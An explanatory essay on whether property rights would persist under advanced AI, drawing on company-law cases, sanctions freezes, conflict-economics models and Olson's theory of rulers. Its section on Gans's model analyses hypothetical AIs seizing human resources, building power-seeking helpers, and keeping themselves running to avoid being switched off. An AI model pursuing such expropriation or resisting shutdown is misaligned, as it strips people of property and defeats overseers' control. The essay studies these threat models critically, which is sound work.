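# Property rights and institutions under advanced AI: will they persist, and who decides?

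## What property rights are and what keeps them in force

A property right is an enforceable claim to use an asset, take its income, exclude other people from it and sell it. Most economic forecasts about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) assume that such claims will remain enforceable, so that people who own shares, land or machines today, or their heirs, will still own them once machines do most of the work. This assumption matters more as people earn less from wages. If AI could one day do essentially all economically useful work at least as well as people, which is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), most people could no longer live by selling their labour. They would live on what they own, or on what owners and governments pass on to them. Whether ownership would survive such a change depends partly on what the machines are like and partly on how ownership already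 works without AI.

### One share in a company

A company share exists only because other people keep a record of it and act on that record, whereas a house or a coin is a physical object. British companies must keep a register of members that lists each member's name and number of shares. Members vote on the company's affairs and receive its dividends.

*Andrew Bland & Anor v Jeanette Keegan* (2024), a Court of Appeal case, shows that shareholders' votes depend on the company's register even when the register is wrong. Jeanette Keegan held all 100 shares of a small company, JDK Construction, from its founding in 2013. In 2015 she transferred 50 of them to Julie, her son's wife. In April 2019, after the family had fallen out, Julie signed a form that moved the other 50 to herself without Jeanette's authority, and the public filings soon showed Julie as sole owner. Two years later Julie voted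 to wind the company up and appoint liquidators. Winding up takes 75% of the votes, so Jeanette could have blocked it if the 50 shares had still been in her name. When the family settled their lawsuit, Julie acknowledged that she did not own the disputed shares. The liquidators' appointment still stood, because nobody had obtained a court order to correct the register. Lord Justice Snowden held that, for the purpose of voting, the members are the people on the register "unless and until the register is rectified", even where a forger has removed someone's name.

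Under the *Companies Act 2006*, the register is prima facie evidence, which stands until somebody rebuts it. A court may order a correction and make the company pay damages. Snowden pointed to an 1868 case in which a broker forged a client's signature and her railway shares ended up with innocent buyers. The court put the client back on the register and ordered the company to pay her missed dividends and compensate the buyers.

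A court order, in turn, takes effect only if people act on it. A company secretary has to change the entry and a bank has to send the money. If they refuse, officers of the state have to be willing to seize goods or make an arrest. Few shareholders ever see this happen. They pay for a share because they expect that the company would send the dividend, that a judge would side with the registered holder if it did not, and that officials would carry out the judgment. Barzel and Allen (2023), in *Economic Property Rights*, measure the right itself by this expectation. The more likely it is that owners can do what they choose with a thing, the stronger their right to it. On this account, lacking a deed makes squatters less secure than legal owners only because it means they can expect less help from the police and the courts.

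### The legal claim and the ability to enjoy the asset

The economist Yoram Barzel built a theory on the difference between two things economists call "property rights". In *The property rights model*, Barzel (2012) called the ability to enjoy a piece of property an economic right, and what the state assigns to a person a legal right. Legal rights usually strengthen economic ones because the state tends to enforce them, but they are neither necessary nor sufficient for them. For example, a thief can enjoy a stolen car without any legal right to it.

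Before 2022, millions of Russians bought shares in Apple, Tesla and other foreign companies through Russian brokers, often on the brokers' advice to diversify for safety. Western governments then put sanctions on the large Russian banks and on the country's main securities depository. The European depositories that hold the shares have records only of the sanctioned Russian institution, not of the individual investors, so they block everything in its name. According to *Collateral Damage* (Starostina, 2025), the freeze hit more than 5 million private investors, and some 3.5 million were still locked out in November 2025, although no Western authority had any formal claim against them. Owners may apply for a licence to recover their assets, but a European lawyer can cost up to 100,000 euros, and in one large broker's data four out of five clients had lost access to about $1,200 or less. Belgium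 and Luxembourg had issued just over fifty individual licences in three and a half years.

Russia has done much the same to Western investors. Sberbank, the country's largest bank, pays dividends to shareholders from "unfriendly" countries into restricted "type C" accounts. The holders can spend the money only on Russian taxes, government bonds and fees (Euromaidan Press, *How did Sberbank's record dividend end up frozen for Western shareholders?*). In June 2026 Moscow extended the block to ordinary bank deposits. According to Reuters, President Putin lifted that extension on 4 August for foreign individuals and for foreign companies' branches registered in Russia. The banks owed these depositors the same money throughout, but two decrees within ten weeks lowered and then raised what the debt was worth to them. A draft law would let the Russian state seize the balances in type C accounts,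 which would end the holders' legal claim too.

These cases also show that a property right is a bundle of rights, and an owner can lose one and keep the rest. Jeanette Keegan lost her vote. The Western holder of Sberbank shares has lost the use of the income, and the Russian holder of Apple shares can neither spend the income nor sell the shares. Contracts also divide the bundle. For example, an employee can use an office but cannot sell it. Barzel and Allen emphasize the residual, which is what remains of an asset's yield after costs. In their usage, whoever controls the residual, legally or not, has the economic right to it.

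Lawyers call control of a thing possession and keep the word "property" for rights that the law sanctions. Geoffrey Hodgson objects that economists of Barzel's school describe possession and call it property. Cole and Grossman, in *The Meaning of Property Rights*, find no consensus among economists on what the term means. Hodgson's objection is a good one, and AI makes it more pressing. A program that holds the password to a bank account has a good deal of control over the money, but it would be misleading to say that the program owns it. It is safer to use "property right" only for the enforceable claim, and to treat the practical ability to enjoy the asset as what that claim is worth to its holder at a given time.

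### Rules, and the power behind them

Registers, courts and company law are institutions. The usual definition of institutions, from the economic historian Douglass North, is "the rules of the game in a society", meaning the constraints that people devise to shape their dealings with one another. Economists model property rights as either exogenous or endogenous. They are exogenous in the standard growth models that descend from Robert Solow's work of the 1950s. These models assume that property rights are well defined and secure and that people trade in markets, and they explain how much people save, invest and produce. Property rights are endogenous when a model uses the choices of people, states or, in some recent work, AIs to explain how secure ownership is.

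Economists can often take property rights as given without harm. A ten-year study of household saving in a stable country, for example, loses little by leaving out the courts. The assumption is riskier when the change under study might alter who holds power, and some AI researchers complain that economists apply it to the world after AGI without examining it.

Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson make the best-known case for the endogenous approach in *Institutions as a Fundamental Cause of Long-Run Growth* (2005). They argue that people disagree about economic rules because different rules make different people rich, and that the side with more political power tends to get the rules it prefers. De jure power comes from law and office, like a parliament's authority to set taxes, while de facto power comes from wealth, weapons, numbers or organisation. Medieval peasants had no say under the constitution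 but could revolt when they managed to act together, and a rich merchant could hire soldiers or win over those in office.

Institutions outlast the conditions that produced them, often by a long time. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), in its background paper to that year's economics prize, calls them "almost by definition persistent" but notes that they do sometimes change. Acemoglu and colleagues give two reasons for this persistence: people in office defend the rules that put them there, and rich groups use their wealth to keep the rules that made them rich. In the same framework, shocks, including new technology, can shift de facto power, and the formal rules may then change as well. AI may enrich present owners, but it may also change who can make others obey, so the stability of the recent past is an uncertain guide to its effects.

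### The ways an owner can lose

Expropriation is the loss of property without the owner's consent and without full compensation. Armed seizure is the most obvious form, but there are many others. Medieval monarchs seized producers' goods, imposed arbitrary taxes and refused to repay their debts. A modern state can force a sale. According to The Moscow Times' *Russian scheme to draw foreign investment sees no uptake* (2025), Russia made foreign investors who wanted to leave sell their assets at a discount of first 50% and later 60%, and it charges departing companies an exit tax of 35%. These sellers are paid, but they lose more than half of the value of their assets.

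Other forms, such as inflation and share dilution, leave the owner's title untouched. If prices double in a year, the 100 that a bond pays at the end of the year buys only what 50 would have bought at the start. Lenders who expected this will have demanded a higher interest rate to compensate, so the loss falls on those whom the inflation surprises. In the case of dilution, someone with 10 of a company's 100 shares is entitled to a tenth of every dividend. If the controlling shareholders issue 900 new shares to themselves for next to nothing, the same 10 shares bring in only a hundredth. The register still shows 10 shares, and a court that looked only at the register would find nothing wrong. If the company had sold the new shares at their full price, the old holder would own a smaller part of a richer company and would have lost nothing.

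Taxation is the hardest to classify. A yearly tax of 4% on the value of an asset that yields 4% leaves the owner with the title but takes all the income, which most people would call confiscatory. A moderate income tax that applies to everybody and that an elected legislature passes by the ordinary procedure is different. No formula separates the two, and much of the argument about AI and property is about where a given policy falls between them.

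People can also become relatively poorer, even to the point of being negligible in the economy, without being expropriated. If a family's farm keeps its value while the rest of the economy grows a hundredfold, the family loses standing, and perhaps political influence, but nobody has taken anything from it. Forecasts about AI sometimes blur this difference, which matters because relative decline and expropriation need different remedies.

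### AI agents in 2026, and three separate questions

AI agents, programs that plan and carry out a task in many steps without a person directing each one, now do business. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, describes an agent called Luna that runs a small shop in San Francisco, where it sets prices, manages the stock and hires employees. Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, has said that an agent could raise money or buy companies, but according to Government Technology she thinks it probably could not set up a limited liability company by itself. Only legal persons can own property, sue or open a bank account, and the law currently treats AI systems as tools, as Brakel (2026) points out in *Should AIs be people too?*, an argument against AI personhood. An agent therefore buys and sells through the account of a person or company, and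 its earnings belong to that person or company.

Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have passed laws declaring that AI cannot be a legal person, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), and other states have similar bills pending. Delaware, the legal home of more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, is considering an "artificial intelligence company" whose affairs an agent would manage. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez explain in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026) that such a company could hold and sell property and sue in its own name at the agent's direction. The draft bill, the Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would require the company's only member to be an existing Delaware entity that swears it can terminate the agent. The programme would end after 30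 months. In mid-November 2026 no legislator had yet introduced the bill. Even if it passes, the agent will own nothing, because the company will own the property and the member will own the company.

"Will people keep their property?" is at least three questions, depending on who might take it.

- **Property against AIs.** AI systems might take what belongs to people by fraud or hacking, or might come to run so many firms, registers and courts that human title counts only as long as they choose to honour it.
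- **Property against one's own government.** A state need not break any law to take property, since it writes the tax code and commands the police. The worry here is that a government with automated police and armies, and an economy that runs without its citizens' work, would have less reason to respect what they own.
- **Property against other people who control AI.** The AI could be perfectly obedient and the danger could lie in whom it obeys: majority owners who dilute the minority, or a company rich enough to write its own regulations.

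The answers to these questions can differ. If engineers made AI do exactly what its operators want, they would do much to protect people from AIs, but they would also give those operators a better tool to use against everyone else. A government strong enough to restrain the owners of AI is also strong enough to expropriate the public. The word "people" is ambiguous too, because humanity could keep every asset on earth while nearly all of them passed to a few thousand individuals. Evidence on one question does not easily apply to the others. If AI agents keep their agreements with one another in an experiment, an investor learns something about AI agents but very little about what the finance ministry will do.

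## Economic models in which owners must defend what they own

Without registers, courts and bailiffs, owners keep only what others cannot take or do not think worth taking. Economists call this situation anarchy, meaning that no authority stands above the parties, and they have built many models of it. Anarchy in this sense exists between states. A shareholder in London has the protection of the law, but the models are still relevant because they can be used to estimate what each side could get without that protection. A side that could get much more than the law now gives it has a reason to change the law or break it.

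### When an asset becomes worth owning

The economist Harold Demsetz gave an early and influential explanation of where property rights come from. In *Toward a Theory of Property Rights* (1967), he argued that people create a right when the gains from having it exceed the cost of defining and policing it. The gains come from dealing with externalities, which are the costs and benefits an action brings to other people and that the person acting has no reason to consider. New technology and new markets change the size of these effects, and so change which rights are worth having.

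His main case is hunting land in eastern Canada, drawn from the anthropologist Eleanor Leacock's research on the Montagnes, a people who lived around Quebec. A hunter who spares a beaver on open land mostly benefits the next hunter, so nobody has much reason to spare one. This did little harm while families hunted for their own food and clothing, and a Jesuit who spent the winter of 1633–34 with the Montagnes recorded nothing like private land. When European traders began to buy furs, hunting increased and overhunting did more damage. By the early eighteenth century groups were claiming plots about two leagues square. An account from 1723 describes hunters marking the trees with their crests, and by the middle of the century the territories were fairly stable. A starving man could still kill and eat a beaver that belonged to someone else if he left the fur and the tail, so the right covered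 only the part of the animal that had become valuable. Similar rights did not develop on the southwestern plains, where the animals had little commercial value and wandered over wide tracts, so boundaries would have taken a great deal of work and saved very little.

On this account, if AI makes land, energy or computing hardware more valuable or cheaper to monitor, people should define ownership of these things more carefully. That gives owners some reason to expect ownership to persist, but no assurance that they will keep what they own, because the theory does not predict who gets which plot. Almost any division of the hunting grounds would have saved the beavers. Demsetz also assumes that the community consents to an owner's rights and will keep others out. In Labrador, however, the families themselves retaliated against trespassers, which works only if the trespasser is not much stronger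 than the family.

### Producing and fighting

The economists Jack Hirshleifer, Stergios Skaperdas, Herschel Grossman and Minseong Kim modelled what happens when strength decides who gets what. In their models, each side divides its resources between producing ("butter") and fighting ("guns"). Spending on guns produces nothing, but a side without guns may lose whatever it produces. A contest function turns each side's spending on force into its chance of winning, or into its share of what the sides are fighting over. In the most common form, according to *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2006), each side's spending is raised to some power, and a side's share is its result divided by the sum of both results. When this exponent, called the decisiveness of the conflict, is high, a small lead in spending wins nearly everything. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no attempt to estimate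 such functions from data, which is a weakness because the models' results depend a good deal on the functions' shape.

In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), Hirshleifer described anarchy as a spontaneous order in which participants seize and defend resources. He found that it lasts only if decisiveness is low and everyone's income stays above the minimum needed to survive. If either condition fails, anarchy may give way to a hierarchy or to something more formless. A technology that makes small leads decisive is therefore dangerous to a world of many independent owners, even if nobody intends to conquer it.

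Whether technology favours the attacker or the defender also matters. *Swords or Plowshares?* (Grossman and Kim, 1995) distinguishes offensive weapons from fortifications, which protect their owner without threatening anyone else. It examines whether there can be an equilibrium in which nobody buys offensive weapons and every claim to property is fully secure without a state. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. As attacking gets easier, the states' welfare first falls and then rises, but they do best when defence has a large advantage, because a small army is then enough to deter an attack. Present owners may also have an advantage unrelated to weapons. In a model by Hafer (2006), summarized in *Equilibrium in the Jungle Edgeworth Box* (Houba and Luttens, 2025), a bias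 in favour of incumbent landholders builds up over time even though everyone starts equal and attack is no easier than defence.

### An example with 200 units

Suppose two sides own 200 units of resources between them. Each unit produces one unit of output unless its owner spends it on force. All output goes into a common pool, and side 1 gets the share m·g1/(m·g1 + g2), where g1 and g2 are the two sides' spending on force and m is side 1's advantage in using it. If m is 100, side 1 gets about 99% of the pool when both sides spend the same amount on force.

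Each side raises its spending until one more unit would lose it as much output as it gains. The pool, Y, is 200 − g1 − g2. Side 1's best choice satisfies g2·Y = g1·(m·g1 + g2), and side 2's satisfies m·g1·Y = g2·(m·g1 + g2). Dividing one equation by the other gives g2 = √m·g1, so the weaker side spends more. Substituting this into either equation gives Y = g1 + g2. The pool and the total spent on force add up to 200, so each is 100 whatever the value of m. Side 1's share is √m/(1 + √m).

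| Side 1's advantage (m) | Side 1 spends on force | Side 2 spends on force | Side 1 gets | Side 2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 33 | 67 | 67 | 33 |
| 100 | 9 | 91 | 91 | 9 |

A hundredfold advantage therefore gives side 1 about 91% of the pool rather than 99%, because side 2 puts ten times as much into force as side 1 does. Side 2 does this because it gains so little from producing. About 91% of all output goes to side 1, so side 2 loses only about 0.09 units of output for each unit it moves from production to force.

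If both sides kept what they owned and nobody armed, a side that owns 100 would still have 100. If it fights, it gets 100·√m/(1 + √m), which is less than 100 however strong it is. But a side with m = 100 that owns only 20 gains from fighting, going from 20 to 91, while its rival falls from 180 to 9.

The figures in the table hold only if each side owns enough to cover the spending they call for. Suppose the two sides are equally good at fighting (m = 1), but side 1 owns 20 and side 2 owns 180. Side 1 would like to spend about 50 but has only 20, so it spends everything. Side 2's best reply is then to spend about 43. Less than a third of the total is wasted, and side 1 ends up with 43 and side 2 with 94. Hirshleifer (1991) described this pattern in *The Paradox of Power*. Poorer contenders often gain on richer ones because they have more reason to put their resources into the struggle. He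 thought this helped explain why politics redistributes income from the rich to the poor. When conflict is decisive enough, the paradox fails and the richer side gains.

Being productive can also be a handicap. In the version of the model in Skaperdas's *Anarchy* (2005), the more productive side gives up more output for every unit it puts into guns, so it arms less. Suppose each side has 100 units and equal fighting ability, but side 1 produces four times as much from each unit. Side 1 then puts 42 units into guns and side 2 puts in 83. Side 1 gets a third of their combined output, about 83, compared with the 400 it could have produced if its property were secure. Side 2 gets 167, well above the 100 it could have produced alone. Skaperdas mentions the steppe peoples who conquered richer settled states, but he warns against taking the result literally, since productive societies are often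 powerful too. Relying on this result would be especially rash with AI, because the same systems might raise output and improve weapons.

### When power and property are out of step

In the 200-unit example, the strong side would have preferred peace if it held 100 units but not if it held 20. The political scientist Robert Powell generalized this result in *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (1996), which models two states bargaining over territory. In the model, a state is dissatisfied if it prefers fighting to the status quo. For a risk-neutral state, this means p − c > q, where p is its chance of winning everything, c is its cost of fighting and q is the share it already holds. A state with an even chance of winning and a cost of 0.2 would attack if it held a tenth of the territory but not if it held half. The risk of war is zero while each state's share of power roughly matches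 its share of territory, and it generally grows with the mismatch. Neither an even balance of power nor the dominance of one state is therefore safe in itself in this model, though scholars of international relations had long argued over which is safer.

A gap can also make an owner lose property without a war. In Powell's model, two states that know everything about each other never fight, because the satisfied state offers the other just enough to make fighting not worthwhile. Suppose the side that owns 180 units faces a rival with 20 units and a hundredfold advantage. The rival could get 91 by fighting, so the rich side hands over 71 to bring the rival's 20 up to 91, and keeps 109. The rich side loses almost 40% of its property under threat, even though there is no fighting and nothing is wasted.

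War comes from uncertainty. If the satisfied state does not know how costly the other would find a war, it may give up more territory than it needs to, or offer too little and provoke an attack. Often its best choice is to offer less and accept some risk of war. Owners who cannot tell how capable an AI system is, or how much its operators would risk, would be in a similar position.

Powell's model leaves out shifts in power over time, the feature that matters most for AI. He keeps p fixed, and a concession does not make the state that receives it stronger. In *A Theory of Power Wars*, Herrera, Morelli and Nunnari let a war reallocate military and political power. They too find that the mismatch between the two is the main cause of war, and that looking ahead usually makes the players more aggressive.

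How much safety a matching share of property provides depends on some strong assumptions, the first of which is the common pool. Suppose instead that the sides fight over a fixed prize of 200, such as land or a company's shares, and each pays for its weapons with its own money. With m = 1, each side still spends 50 and ends up with 50. With m = 100, the weaker side nearly gives up, because it has almost no chance of winning and now bears the full cost of trying. Each side spends only about 2, and the stronger side ends up with 196. If it already owned half of the prize, it would nearly double its property by fighting, and it would gain from fighting whenever its advantage exceeded about 2.4. Powell's rule still holds, since the strong side's prospects in a fight have also risen to nearly everything, but it is no longer true that a strong side with half the wealth has no reason to fight. Much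 of what shareholders own looks more like the fixed prize than the common pool.

The example also has only one round. Skaperdas gives a two-period case in which two states share 100 units per period and must each spend 20 on arms. If they split the units evenly, each nets 30 per period. If they fight in the first period, the war destroys 20 units and each can expect only 20. But the winner eliminates the loser, needs no more arms and has the next 100 units to itself, so each side expects 50 in the second period. A state that values a second-period unit at more than half a first-period unit will therefore choose war. Patience favors war here because a single victory is permanent, although it usually favors keeping agreements, since a cheat loses future trade and reputation.

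Finally, the comparison with peace assumes that peace is available. In the contest itself, an unarmed side loses everything to a rival that spends anything on arms, so neither can safely disarm alone. Skaperdas points out that both sides still have good reasons to settle, because war is destructive, its outcome is uncertain, and it tends to leave the winner with a poor mix of resources, such as land without people to work it. Even if they settle, they will arm, because guns improve their terms. How much they arm depends on how they expect to divide what is in dispute, and they arm less under norms that give less weight to threats. Skaperdas concedes that ideas such as legitimacy hardly appear in this work, although they seem to matter in practice. That is a large omission for a theory of property, since most people leave their neighbour's car alone without calculating whether they would gain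 by taking it.

### The jungle

*Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) simplifies further by assuming that using force consumes no resources. Everyone has a known rank in strength, and a stronger agent can take anything from a weaker one, who does not resist. A jungle equilibrium is an allocation in which no agent wants to take more and is able to do so. If the goods are houses and each agent can use one, the strongest takes the house he likes best, the second strongest takes his favourite among the rest, and so on. A market in which the buyers hold different amounts of gold would allocate the houses in the same way, with gold in place of strength.

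Under standard assumptions the equilibrium is also efficient, meaning that nobody could gain without somebody else losing. Textbooks praise competitive markets for this property, and Rubinstein describes the article as partly a rhetorical exercise to make students notice how little that praise establishes. Whether the outcome is acceptable depends on the initial holdings in a market and on the distribution of strength in a jungle. Forecasts that an economy run by AI will be efficient could likewise be accurate even if the weakest end up with nothing.

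In Piccione and Rubinstein's jungle model, the weak keep something only because everyone's capacity to consume is assumed to be limited. Without this assumption, they acknowledge, the strongest agent takes everything. They justify it by pointing to physical limits on what people can consume, and they leave out the desire for wealth as a source of influence or status. This justification is reasonable for food and houses, but much weaker for a government, a company or an AI system that can always use more hardware to further its goals.

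Houba and Luttens add trade. In their model, the stronger agent can seize goods up to a limit, and then the two agents bargain over what they hold. In their example, there are 4 units of each of two goods. If the stronger agent has no bargaining skill, it seizes the bundle it likes best, and the weaker agent ends up with about 1.7 units of each good after trading. If the stronger agent has all the bargaining skill, it seizes a bundle it likes less, all of one good and a quarter of the other, because this leaves the weaker agent desperate to trade. The weaker agent then ends up with 0.75 units of each. The weaker agent's losses depend heavily on how well the stronger agent bargains, which is discouraging for people who expect to negotiate with systems more persuasive than they are.

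### Gans's AI in the jungle

The economist Joshua Gans added an AI to this economy in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018). He begins with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns the whole earth into paperclip factories. Gans's model has one AI and many humans, whom he ranks by strength from 0 to 1. Each human holds some resources.

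Under Proposition 1, the AI takes everything if it is stronger than every human and can always use more resources. An AI that makes paperclips might not meet the second condition, since paperclips need metal and most of the world is not metal. Gans answers that the AI can invest in technology to make paperclips from other materials.

Proposition 2 drops the assumption that the AI is strong from the start. The AI begins with no power and must spend resources to gain it, and each increase in strength lets it rob the humans below its new level. It goes all the way to the top if, at every level, the next human's resources exceed what the AI must spend to become strong enough to overpower him. Suppose that humans hold 200 units of resources, spread evenly over strengths from 0 to 1, and that reaching strength s takes 50·s² units. Even at the top, the AI spends at a rate of only 100 and gains at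 a rate of 200, so it takes everything. If reaching strength s takes 200·s² units instead, the rate of spending matches the rate of gain at s = 1/2. The AI then spends 50 units to take 100 from the weaker half of humanity, and leaves the stronger half alone because robbing them would take more resources than it would bring in.

Proposition 3, the reassuring one, rests on two assumptions. Gans assumes that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with specific goals of their own (A1), and that gaining power requires a capability for accumulating power (A2). To gain power, the paperclip AI would therefore have to switch on a specialist in seizing resources. That specialist would want power, not paperclips, and would be stronger than the paperclip AI, so it would take the paperclip AI's resources and spend them on more power. The paperclip AI can foresee this and prefers some paperclips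 to none, so it never switches the specialist on. It will switch on research AIs, because they cannot take anything from it, and a research AI has the same reason not to build a power-seeker.

The argument cleverly uses the problem that people fear, that of keeping a stronger agent with different goals from acting against its maker. This control problem applies to AIs as well as to humans. Gans concludes that such an AI would stay powerless and get its resources by voluntary trade, so it could not make humans worse off. Even if the rest holds, this last step goes too far, because an AI that buys up land or undersells a workshop can do a great deal of harm through voluntary trade. But it would not have expropriated anybody, which is what matters for property rights.

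### Do the two assumptions hold?

Gans supports A1 with an observation dating back to Charles Babbage, that specialists do mental work better than generalists. This shows that building specialists is faster, but A1 requires it to be the only way. If an AI can also improve by itself, even slowly, it can accept the slower pace and keep control, and Proposition 2 applies again. Present systems do not suggest that every skill needs a separate agent. Luna, the agent that runs the San Francisco shop, handles several different jobs. Gans accepts that the danger would return if a single AI could change itself while keeping its original goals, and he says his paper cannot settle whether such an AI is possible.

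The argument also assumes that the specialist's goals differ from its maker's. Humans cannot install everything they want in a machine, but an AI might copy itself, or build a helper whose goal is to fetch resources for the original. Gans replies that the helper could never be certain its job was done. Because being switched off is irreversible, it would keep itself running and go on collecting power just in case. That may be right for a single-minded maximizer with a badly specified goal, but it is less convincing for a helper that cares about paperclips as much as its maker does, since that helper would also want the resources used for paperclips. The protection therefore lasts only while AIs cannot give their successors the goals they want. An AI that learned to do this before humans learned to do it with AIs would be free to build the power-seeker, and humans would still be unable to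 control either.

A2 looks weaker still. It requires a clear distinction between gaining power and doing other things, but Gans himself blurs it when he counts new ways of trading for resources among the means of appropriation. Research into materials or computer security can produce weapons whether or not anyone intended it to. Wealth is also a source of de facto power. A paperclip AI that grew rich through honest trade could eventually hire guards, lawyers and lobbyists without ever activating a specialist in gaining power.

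Proposition 3 is about what AIs will choose, but people can also build power-seeking AI. A government or company that wants an automated army may misjudge the risk of losing control of it, or may accept that risk because a rival is building one too. Even if the army stays obedient, it threatens the property of everyone its operators might turn it against.

The jungle model is too pessimistic in one respect, because nobody in it can form a coalition. Proposition 1 therefore requires the AI to be stronger only than each human individually. A man with a machine gun is stronger than any unarmed person he meets, but he does not own the town, because the townspeople have a police force. Piccione and Rubinstein left coalitions out on purpose and found in early work that their stability is subtle. AIs might form coalitions too, and the strongest coalition can protect its members' property or take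 everyone else's.

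## Economic models in which political power sets property rights

Most governments are already strong enough to seize almost any house or company within their borders, yet they leave a great deal in private hands. Economists offer two main explanations. Rulers may gain by holding back, or other people may be able to punish them for seizing property. Advanced AI could weaken both that incentive and the threat of punishment.

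### The bandit who settles down

*Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson 1993) develops a theory of government from a puzzle about China in the 1920s. Warlords taxed their subjects heavily and kept much of the money. Yet most subjects of the warlord Feng Yu-hsiang apparently preferred him to roving bandits such as White Wolf, whose army he defeated.

In Olson's model, a roving bandit takes everything he can carry, because whatever he leaves will go to the next bandit. People who expect to be robbed this way produce little. A bandit who holds a territory and keeps other thieves out can collect every year, so he gains more by taking only part of what people produce and leaving them a reason to work and save. He also gains by paying for roads and public order. If he collects a third of any increase in national income, he will keep spending on them until another dollar would add less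 than three dollars to that income. Olson compared this ruler to a rancher who guards and waters his cattle for his own benefit. The ruler raises taxes until a further increase would bring in less money.

Suppose people produce 1 − t when the tax rate is t. A ruler who lives on tax alone collects t(1 − t), which is largest at t = 1/2. If he owns a share s of the economy, he also receives that share of what remains after tax, so his income is t(1 − t) + s(1 − t)². Setting the derivative to zero gives t = (1 − 2s)/(2 − 2s).

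| Ruler's share of the economy | Best tax rate | Output | Ruler's income | Everyone else's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| A quarter | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Half | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A ruler who owns half of the economy stops taxing, because a tax would reduce his income as an owner by more than it would raise in revenue. The same reasoning applies to a voting majority. *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (McGuire and Olson, 1996) proved that a majority earning income in the market always redistributes less to itself than an autocrat would, and that a majority with a large enough share of market income redistributes nothing.

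For most voters, that share consists largely of wages. If AI does the work, a majority that used to earn half of national income may earn very little of it, and so move from the bottom row of the table towards the top. It would then gain from a 50% tax, even though its preferences had not changed. Voters who own stock in the companies that run the AI would move less.

### When output stops depending on owners

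In this example, the ruler leaves owners something only because output falls when they keep less. If machines produce the same amount whatever their owners receive, output is 1 at every tax rate t. A ruler who lives on tax then collects t, so his best rate is 1. Owning a share s of the economy no longer restrains him either, because his income is t + s(1 − t), which rises with t as long as anyone else owns anything.

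In Olson's model, even partial automation can raise the tax rate a ruler chooses, because it makes production less responsive to taxation. Suppose output is 1 − e·t, where t is the tax rate and e measures how strongly production responds to it. Revenue is highest at t = 1/(2e), which reaches 100% when e falls to 1/2. Full confiscation would then cut output in half, but the ruler would still choose it because the remaining 0.5 is more than he could collect at any lower rate. A ruler who owns half of the economy would levy no tax when e is 1, but would set a rate of 50% when e is 1/2.

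A ruler who takes all the output has a strong incentive to maintain the machines, because he keeps anything extra they produce. Such a country might have excellent power stations and well-kept data centres while their former owners have nothing.

New investment could restore some restraint. Suppose that existing machines yield 1 a year and never wear out. If the ruler takes all of it, private owners stop investing and he receives 1 a year forever. If he takes half, they keep investing and output grows at a rate g. If he discounts future income at a rate r, taking everything is worth 1/r to him and taking half is worth 0.5/(r − g), so taking half is worth more if g is more than half of r. A ruler who discounts at 6% a year needs growth of more than 3% a year to prefer taking half, while one who discounts at 40% because he doubts that he will survive the next war needs more than 20%.

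Very fast growth after AGI would therefore favour owners only if the growth depended on them. If a government's own AI systems could choose and build new plants as well as private firms do, leaving property in private hands would add nothing to growth. Central planners have usually been bad at this, but owners who rely on that record are assuming that AI will not make planners much better.

A ruler's time horizon also affects whether he respects property. Olson argued that a ruler with a year left in office gains by seizing any asset that would yield less tax in that year than it is worth. He thought subjects therefore had good reason to wish their king a long life. AI might lengthen the ruler's horizon if automated security protects him from coups, or shorten it if an arms race convinces him that he has to win this year or lose everything.

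Capital that can leave the country restrains a ruler in the same way as people who stop working. The same formula applies if e is the fraction of the tax base that would leave under full taxation, so the ruler taxes at less than the full rate only if more than half would leave. Olson observed that capital often flees dictatorships for stable democracies, even when it earns only a modest return there. Software can cross a border in seconds but a data centre and its power supply cannot, so owners would be safer if most of the value were in the software, provided that another country would protect it.

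These models assume the ruler wants revenue. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), a post on an economics blog, expresses doubt that real dictators behave much like profit-maximizers and mentions Stalin and Mao. Olson himself thought that rulers' appetite for military power and prestige cost their subjects far more than palaces did. A tax rate of 100% is therefore not a forecast, since a government may respect property out of habit or belief even when it could profit by taking it. Some governments have also acted against their interest in revenue by ruining farmers whose taxes they needed.

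### Why governments pay for courts

A ruler can refrain from taking property without spending money to protect it. In *The Origins of State Capacity* (2009), Timothy Besley and Torsten Persson asked why some governments do spend money on protection. They treat legal capacity, the ability to enforce contracts and protect owners, as an investment a government makes in advance, like a road. Fiscal capacity, the ability to collect taxes, is a similar investment, and each makes the other more worthwhile.

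Suppose courts cost the government 3 and raise private incomes by 20. A government that can collect only a tenth of the increase gets 2 back and has no financial reason to build the courts, while one that can collect a quarter gets 5 back and does. Higher incomes, in turn, make it worth paying for a better tax office.

Politics affects how much a government invests in these things because a different government may end up using them. In Besley and Persson's model, a ruling group invests more if it expects to stay in power, or expects the revenue to go to something every group wants, such as defence against a foreign enemy. It invests less if a rival may take over the tax office and use it against the group's own supporters.

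AI would probably lower the cost of legal capacity, since software can do much of the work of clerks and tax inspectors. Its effect on the benefit of legal capacity is harder to predict. If millions of firms and AI agents trade with one another, reliable courts add a great deal to taxable income. If a few companies produce nearly everything, they may settle most disputes internally or by private arbitration, and a government interested in revenue would lose little by neglecting the courts that small owners use. Even good courts mainly protect owners from one another, and if a government can dismiss the judges, something other than the courts has to make it keep its promises.

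### Binding the king

Olson's autocrat would gain from a credible promise never to confiscate anything, because people would then invest more. But nobody can enforce such a promise against him. Economists call this a commitment problem. A party that will be stronger later cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms.

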